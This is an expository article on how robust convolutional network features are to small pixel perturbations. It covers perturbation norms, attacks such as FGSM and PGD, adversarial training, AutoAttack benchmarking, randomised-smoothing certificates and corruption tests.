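# Robustness of convolutional neural network features to small pixel perturbations

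## Image features, small perturbations and what it means to be robust

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what an image shows. Many simple arithmetic operations, one after another, turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and a short final step turns the features into an answer such as "cat" or "lorry". A CNN is robust if small changes to the pixels have little effect on its features and answer. Ordinary CNNs are not very robust. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a common network, ResNet-18, on small photographs, and it labelled 91.7% of new images correctly. They then used attack programs to change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, in whichever direction caused errors.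 The network labelled none of the altered images correctly.

### From pixels to features

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values, for red, green and blue. Files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. This is the format of CIFAR-10, the collection of 60,000 photographs in ten equal classes used for the result above. Listed in a fixed order, an image's values form a vector x, a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. A change to the image is a second vector, δ, added to x.

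The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The products add up to 0 over an even patch of sky and to 3 over a vertical edge with black on the left and white on the right. The results form a grid called a feature map, which here shows where the image has vertical edges. Training sets the weights, and each layer of the network applies many filters in parallel.

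Each layer then passes its results through a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Without this step, the layers would together compute just one weighted sum of the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Pooling shrinks the map by replacing each small block, typically 2 × 2, with its largest value or its average. A stride greater than 1 also shrinks the map. A filter with stride 2 moves two pixels at a time, so it produces a quarter as many results. Shrinking the map saves computation and lets later filters draw on a wider area of the original image.

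The last of these layers outputs a feature vector Φ(x), usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. The final classifier computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, treats all the earlier layers as a change of variables that gradually makes this linear step sufficient.

Redgrave and Czajka define a feature as any function from images to real numbers, so a feature need not come from training. Examples include one output of a deep network, the average brightness of a picture, and the geometric moments that engineers define by formula.

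### The size of a change

Two measures of δ recur throughout the field, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give both as members of one family, the p-norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign. The L2 norm is ordinary length:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

A perturbation budget ε caps one of these norms. Under the most common budget, an L-infinity norm of 8/255, all 3,072 values may change at once, each by up to about 0.031 in either direction.

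The L2 length is greatest when every value changes by the full amount, which gives (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule that, for the same change per pixel, a p-norm budget grows as d^(1/p), where d is the number of values in the image. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, with 150,528 values, the same 8/255 allows an L2 length of about 12.2, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

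Even at a fixed size, the L2 and L-infinity norms permit different changes. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each. This change has an L2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.73 and an L-infinity norm of 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows either this change or a faint change across the whole picture, while the L-infinity budget allows only the faint one.

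### Why "imperceptible" is a convention

Papers often call any perturbation within such a budget imperceptible, more out of habit than on the basis of measurements. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

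Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption. Participants strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, and 42 of them passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, two perturbations each altered 288 red values, one at random locations and the other around the eyes. At equal strength, the two have the same size under every pixel norm, so people would have noticed both at the same strength if any such norm tracked perception. The median was 62 brightness levels for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes, a difference that no pixel norm can explain. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which a real inspector often cannot do.

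Viewing studies do not give a fixed threshold either. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, flashed two images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a few reports of a change are false alarms. Detection rates for perturbed images vary widely. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people examples of perturbed images, then bird photographs one at a time. Detection passed 80% at 8/255 but was poor at the smallest budgets. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew to look for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. The studies used different attacks and procedures, so none of these rates can be attributed to the budget alone.

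The choice of attack makes a large difference, even when the perturbation limit is the same. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks limited to 8/255 and measured how much each changed the images with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's inner activations to approximate human judgement of how different two images look. One attack scored 7.7 times as high as the other because it altered 99.3% of the pixels instead of 61.3%.

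Some researchers now consider visibility when they describe a perturbation or choose its size. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255 and calls the change small, without claiming that it is invisible. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical examples and decided by majority vote that 16/255 was imperceivable.

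A worse problem is that a change within the budget can alter what the picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) presents perturbations within 8/255 that turn a house into a road, or sea into a mountain, for people as well as for the model. Standard scoring counts these as successful attacks, although the model's new answer is arguably right. 8/255 is best understood as an agreed limit for testing, which makes results comparable between laboratories.

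### Noise, chosen perturbations and shifts

A classifier is robust at an image, within a given budget, if no allowed change alters its answer. Robustness therefore depends on which changes are allowed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, distinguish three kinds of change. Random noise, such as grain from a camera sensor, changes pixel values independently of the network. In an adversarial perturbation, someone who knows the network picks δ to do the most damage, usually with an algorithm that follows the network's gradients. A geometric transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, moves the content of the image.

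Fawzi and colleagues compare the shortest perturbations that change the label in a random direction and in the most damaging direction. The random perturbation must be longer by a factor on the order of √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is about 55. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a much fainter pattern chosen to mislead it. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks from the 2010s, the chosen perturbations were on average 100 times shorter than a typical image vector.

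Pixel norms are a poor measure of how visible a geometric change is. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, people can hardly see a slight rotation or shift, yet the norm of the difference can be large. In the extreme case, an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 1, so the change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 55.4, but a viewer sees the same stripes.

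A network that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images perturbed to raise its error, with an L-infinity limit on the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 49.0% under L-infinity attacks but 4.8% under attacks that slightly warp the image.

### How far a feature can move

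For a single feature f, calculus gives an estimate of the effect of any small perturbation:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

The gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the feature changes with each pixel value. The change in the feature is approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of the perturbation. For the edge filter described earlier, this formula is exact and the gradient is the filter's nine weights. Brightening the right column by ε and darkening the left column by ε raises the output by 6ε, the largest increase possible within the L-infinity budget.

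The same reasoning gives the first-order worst case for any feature. Under an L-infinity budget, the δ that changes the feature most moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the feature changes by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Under an L2 budget, δ points along the gradient, and the feature changes by ε times the gradient's length. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive both results for a network's training error, and the same steps apply to a feature.

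A chosen perturbation moves a feature much more than a random one because its contributions add up, whereas random contributions mostly cancel. Suppose that all 3,072 gradient entries have size 0.01. At 8/255, a chosen perturbation moves the feature by about 0.96, while random signs of the same strength typically move it by about 0.017, 55 times less. The first-order formula is exact only for vanishingly small δ, but in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues the first-order term dominated at the sizes that attacks use.

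A gradient describes the neighbourhood of one image. The Lipschitz constant covers all of them. It is the smallest number K for which

‖Φ(u) − Φ(v)‖₂ ≤ K ‖u − v‖₂

holds for every pair of images u and v, so it caps the change in output per unit of change in input. If K is 5, a perturbation of L2 length 1.74 moves the feature vector by at most 8.7. For a single differentiable feature, as Luo and colleagues set out, K equals the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere.

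For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant for the whole chain. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1, and a convolution contributes its spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any vector. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this product can be far too pessimistic. Ten layers that each stretch by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024, although there may be no perturbation that every layer doubles. A small bound therefore guarantees stability, but a network with a large bound may or may not be stable.

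### Invariance, stability and discriminability

Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, call a representation Φ invariant to shifts if it has the same value for an image and every shifted copy of it. Stability is a weaker requirement, under which a small change to the image can change the features, but only slightly. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the features can change relative to the size of the change in the image.

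A representation can be stable to one kind of change and unstable to another, so a claim of stability needs to specify the kind of change. The Fourier modulus records how strongly each wave pattern, from broad to fine, is present in an image and discards where the waves lie, so it is invariant to shifts. It is also stable to additive pixel changes, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the usual scaling. But a slight stretch of the image changes the frequencies of the fine waves, and Bruna and Mallat note that the resulting difference in the Fourier modulus can be arbitrarily large.

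Discriminability is in tension with stability. Mallat expresses it as a margin, requiring images from different classes to have feature vectors at least some fixed distance apart. A feature equal to 7 for every image is perfectly stable but useless for classification. Its gradient and Lipschitz constant are zero, and no attack can change it, whatever the budget. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with only this feature gives every image the same label, so its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%.

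Less contrived features have a milder form of the same weakness. Average brightness stays the same when the content shifts within the frame, and an L-infinity perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε. But Mallat observes that averaging over a whole image eliminates nearly all the information in it. Too much invariance is also harmful, because a feature invariant to every deformation could not tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, since one can be gradually deformed into the other.

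A feature's stability has to be judged relative to the gap it leaves between classes. Dividing every feature by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but it shrinks the gaps between classes just as much, so the classifier is no more robust. Fawzi and colleagues give an example of how a small gap makes a classifier fragile. One class of images has a vertical stripe and the other a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. If the stripes have equal area, average brightness separates the classes without error, and it is as stable as before. But the gap is only 2a, so changing each pixel by slightly more than a is enough to get an image misclassified. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripe also makes no errors on unperturbed images, but fooling it would require redrawing the stripe.

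## How robustness is measured

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. There are too many perturbations to check them all. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise by 8 steps, fall by 8 or stay the same, there would be more than 10^1,465 combinations. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers instead find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack searches for a perturbation within the budget that makes the network misclassify an image. Because it can miss some of these, the share of images still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, so the share of images that are classified correctly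 and have a certificate is a lower bound. Robustness to random damage, such as blur or sensor noise, is tested separately.

### From one gradient step to many

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of image x. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

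x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack computes the gradient of the loss in one backward pass. It then takes the first-order worst-case step from the previous section, using the loss instead of a feature.

For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single long step can miss perturbations that many short steps would find.

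Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short steps:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient at the current image and moves every value by a small step α. The projection Π then returns the image to the permitted region. Under an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid brightness range. For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 can reach at most 108. If its current value is 107, a step of 2 takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108.

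Measured robustness depends on the number of steps in the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Evaluating it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 10 points.

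Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, although they could not rule out rare perturbations with a much higher loss.

### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as part of training. Mądry and colleagues define adversarial training as a min-max problem:

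min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation for each training image, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss low despite those perturbations. In practice, each round of training runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a low enough loss on an image would prove the network robust on that image. PGD solves it only approximately, so this training does not guarantee robustness.

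Adversarial training can fail if the attack that generates the training examples is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large FGSM perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces but were not robust to PGD. Training on random noise also works poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM perturbations cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or more.

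A small network may lack the capacity for adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

### Masked gradients

PGD can also fail because the gradient does not indicate which perturbations cause errors, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stops changing the image. Slightly larger changes still push values over a rounding threshold and can cause errors.

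In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking gradients. Some contained steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. Others randomly changed each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Still others ran the image through long loops of computation in which gradients shrank towards zero or grew without limit.

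Athalye and colleagues built an attack for each problem. For a step like rounding, their program runs the defence normally in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. For a random defence, it averages the gradient over many draws. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy, and defeated the seventh partly.

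Athalye and colleagues also say that masking is likely if FGSM beats PGD, if random search finds errors that PGD misses, or if an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access. Another check is to raise the perturbation budget. Once every value can move by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so if a classifier still appears accurate, the attack is missing errors that exist. These signs do not catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it, because the usual remedy, designing a stronger attack for each suspect network, is slow.

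### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defence have to choose the attack, its step size and its number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices. The paper attributes many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the loss it usually uses.

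Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The network derives its probabilities from raw class scores, and the scale of these scores can mask the gradient. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 200, the other has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every answer unchanged but raises the probability to 0.12, which gives PGD a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein therefore add a loss that does not depend on scale:

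DLR = −(s_y − max_{i≠y} sᵢ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s_y is the score of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio loss, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

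Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the version with the new loss. Mądry and colleagues' approach held up much better, with their published network scoring 44.0% against a reported 47.0%.

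*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this procedure to rank models publicly, with fixed datasets and budgets. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, mark entries that used extra training data, and list a lower robust accuracy if anyone finds a stronger attack.

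RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, networks whose outputs are randomised, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack tests these reliably. This leaves out some defences that might be sound.

AutoAttack can still miss errors in networks that meet the rules. One network's creators reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, with a large share of the errors found only by Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%. The software now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

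### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

A single budget reveals only part of a network's behaviour. The alternative is to find, for each image x, the length d(x) of the shortest perturbation that causes an error, with d(x) = 0 if the network already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget then follows:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

Suppose that network A has distances of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20 steps on five images, and network B has 0, 9, 9, 9 and 9. At a budget of 8, A scores 40% and B 80%. At a budget of 12, A scores 20% and B 0%. A ranking at 8 would put B far ahead and would not show that its score falls to 0% at a slightly larger budget.

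In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimate the whole curve with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the shortest successful perturbation. They start with seven attack algorithms and a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). Their program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per query, and for each image it keeps the shortest perturbation that any attack found. Because this perturbation can't be shorter than the true minimum, further computation can lower the curve but never raise it. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's, the new network can be rejected without further testing.

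The ensembles were built on 17 networks and compared with AutoAttack on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, they matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 networks for L2 perturbations and on 10 for L-infinity. At the standard L-infinity budget alone, they matched or beat it on only 5 and were weaker by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a good test at the standard budget, and the new method improves on it mostly over the rest of the curve.

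Rankings depend on the L2 budget. Across a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. At the standard budget of 0.5, one network scored 71.1% and another 58.9%, but the second overtook the first at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues summarise each network's curve by its area, as a percentage of the area obtained by using the best network for each image. By this measure, the second network is slightly ahead, with 60.4% to the first's 59.5%. Rankings also depend on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the best L-infinity curve ranked in the bottom half under every other norm they tried. All the attacks in the ensemble use gradients, so the method can greatly overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradients.

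### Changes in the features

Every measure so far depends on the final label, but a perturbation can change the features a lot without changing the label. This matters to anyone who uses the features directly, for example to search for similar images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that researchers often use distance between CNN features to approximate visual similarity, which fails if two images that look identical have very different features.

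Two simple measures compare the feature vector Φ before and after a perturbation. Relative displacement is the length of the change as a fraction of the original length, and cosine similarity compares directions only:

D = ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖₂ / ‖Φ(x)‖₂

C = Φ(x) · Φ(x + δ) / (‖Φ(x)‖₂ ‖Φ(x + δ)‖₂)

If the features do not change, D is 0 and C is 1. Neither measures how close the classifier came to changing its answer. For example, a network might have three features. Its classifier uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog", and ignores the third. The original features are (10, 8, 0), so "cat" leads by 2. The label stays "cat" under all the changes below.

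| Features after the change | Relative displacement | Cosine similarity | Lead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9.1, 8.9, 0) | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| (20, 16, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| (10, 8, 12.8) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 |

The change to (9.1, 8.9, 0) is small by both measures but reduces the lead by nine tenths. Doubling every feature increases the lead, although it produces a large displacement and leaves cosine similarity at 1. The change to (10, 8, 12.8) is large by both measures but has no effect on this classifier, although it could ruin the results of an image search that uses all three features. Reporting the lead between classes alongside either measure is therefore useful.

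The result also depends on how the perturbation was chosen. Averaging D over random noise measures typical behaviour. Running PGD with D in place of the loss can search for the worst case. The random start is then essential, because D is at its minimum of zero on the original image, so the gradient of D² is zero there.

Invariance scores examine one unit, meaning one number inside the network, at a time. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, describe a score from 2009 that says a unit "fires" when its value exceeds a threshold, set so that it fires on 1% of all images. The score divides the unit's firing rate on transformed copies of chosen images, such as rotated or shifted ones, by its overall firing rate:

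score = local firing rate / global firing rate

A unit that fires on 60% of the copies and 1% of all images scores 60. The chosen images need to contain the pattern the unit responds to, because otherwise a low score may only mean the pattern is absent.

The threshold hides changes that don't cross it. With a threshold of 5, a unit that falls from 50 to 6 still counts as firing. Quiroga and colleagues also object that the 1% figure has no stated justification and that the original method scores a whole network by its most invariant units alone. They prefer measures based on how much a unit's value varies. Their method arranges the values in a grid, with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. An invariant unit has the same value along each row. So does a unit stuck at zero, so variation along the rows means little unless it is compared with variation down the columns.

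Single-unit scores also don't measure the effect on the network's prediction. Small, coordinated changes across many units can alter the prediction, while a very unstable unit may have no influence on it.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Lipschitz bounds can prove robustness but are often too loose to be useful. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead build a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, uses f to label the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

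Suppose that f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2) · [q(p_A) − q(p_B)]

and q(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, q(0.9) is about 1.28 and q(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

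In the proof for two classes, the most vulnerable f that returns the top label with probability p_A is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Shifting the image towards that boundary by a distance r lowers q(p_A) by r/σ. In the worked case, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 1.28 to 0.68, so even the worst f returns the top label 75% of the time. At a shift of 0.64, this probability falls to 50% and the answer can flip. No method that uses only the probabilities of the two labels can certify a larger radius.

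The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies even to very large networks. But the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the common routine, which estimates only p_A and uses R = σ · q(p_A). This gives the same 0.64 here, but it discards information when the remaining probability is spread over many classes. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the full formula would give 0.83.

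Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

The guarantee covers perturbations up to a given L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 includes every perturbation with an L-infinity norm up to just under 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. The guarantee also applies only to the label g predicts, so the features of f may still change a great deal.

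More noise can extend the certified radius, but it makes images harder to classify. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. The best setting for a radius of 3.0 had a clean accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12%.

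### Corruption tests

Many failures in use come from fog, blur or compression, with no attacker involved. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to test for them. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at 5 levels of severity. Networks are not supposed to train on any of these 75 variants, because the aim is to measure how they handle damage they have not met. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the score for a corruption type c:

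CE_c = (sum of the network's error rates over the 5 severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves as a reference so that corruptions hard for every network do not dominate. The mean corruption error averages CE_c over the 15 types. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, to separate resistance to corruption from general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on this relative score between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

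A companion test, ImageNet-P, changes an image gradually over a sequence of frames. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes one ImageNet-P score, the flip rate, which measures how often the predicted label changes along the sequence, again relative to AlexNet. Tests that shift an image by one pixel similarly measure how often the predicted label changes.

An average can hide a serious weakness. A network with a corruption error of 40% on 14 corruption types and 190% on a fifteenth has a mean of 50%, the same as a network with an error of 50% on all 15. If the fifteenth type were fog, the first network would be a bad choice for a car's camera.

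Average-case scores also don't show what a chosen perturbation could do. In the previous section's example, random signs typically moved a feature by 0.017, and a chosen perturbation of the same strength moved it by 0.96. If the classifier changes its answer when the feature moves by 0.5, random noise would have to move the feature 29 times as far as it typically does. The classifier would therefore get a perfect score on a noise test, but an attack at the same budget would succeed every time. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a gap of this kind in a real defence, which still gave substantial protection against common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it.

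## The view that near-linear responses in many dimensions cause the sensitivity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the sensitivity comes from many small effects adding up. If a feature responds to the pixels roughly as a weighted sum does, thousands of tiny changes, each with the same sign as its pixel's weight, add up to a large change in the feature. The first report of the problem in deep networks, a year earlier, had suggested nearly the opposite cause, that the networks are too irregular.

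### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a wrong label l of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The smallest change r that makes a network give an image a chosen label l is usually too hard to find exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for l, adjusting the balance to get the smallest r that still worked. This succeeded for every image tested on every network. AlexNet labelled a range of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they were changed this way. Over 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

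They also used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits. For one small network, deliberately chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel cut accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

Two results from Szegedy and colleagues fit poorly with their own explanation of the images that fool a network. They suggested that these images form very rare "pockets", spread so densely that one lies near almost every real image, just as there is a fraction near every point on the number line. In one experiment, they trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images and scaled up the perturbations made for the first to a size of 0.1. The second network mislabelled 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. There is no obvious reason for two networks to have pockets in the same places.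 Linear classifiers were also fooled, and they cannot have pockets because a linear classifier separates two classes with one flat boundary.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt to trace the instability through the layers of AlexNet by calculating an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Their product is about 793,000, which allows very large amplification but does not prove that any occurs. Szegedy and colleagues add that the bounds do not explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

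### Copying another image's features

In 2015, Sabour and colleagues attacked the features directly. Their method starts from a source image I_s and an unrelated guide image I_g, and searches for an image I that looks like the source but has the guide's features at some layer k. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes the problem as

minimise ‖Φₖ(I) − Φₖ(I_g)‖₂² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < ε

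Sabour and colleagues perturbed an image so that its internal features came close to those of a second image, the guide, without using a label. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they then used a separate technique to reconstruct pictures from the altered features, and the reconstructions resembled the guide. The instability therefore isn't confined to the final classifier.

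The number of pixels in an image helps explain how a perturbation could move thousands of features to chosen values, rather than only change one label. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, while AlexNet's late layers have 4,096 features. If those features were independent weighted sums of the pixels, some change to the image would produce any chosen set of feature values, and more than 146,000 dimensions would remain for making that change smaller. Whether it would fit within a given budget depends on the weights.

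### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues took the failure of linear classifiers as their starting point. Let a feature be a weighted sum w · x of the pixel values. A perturbation δ changes it by exactly w · δ, and if no pixel value may move by more than ε, then

w · δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ|

Setting δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) turns both inequalities into equalities, so the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This holds for any weighted sum of pixels, whether the weights are learned or, as in geometric moments, set by a formula.

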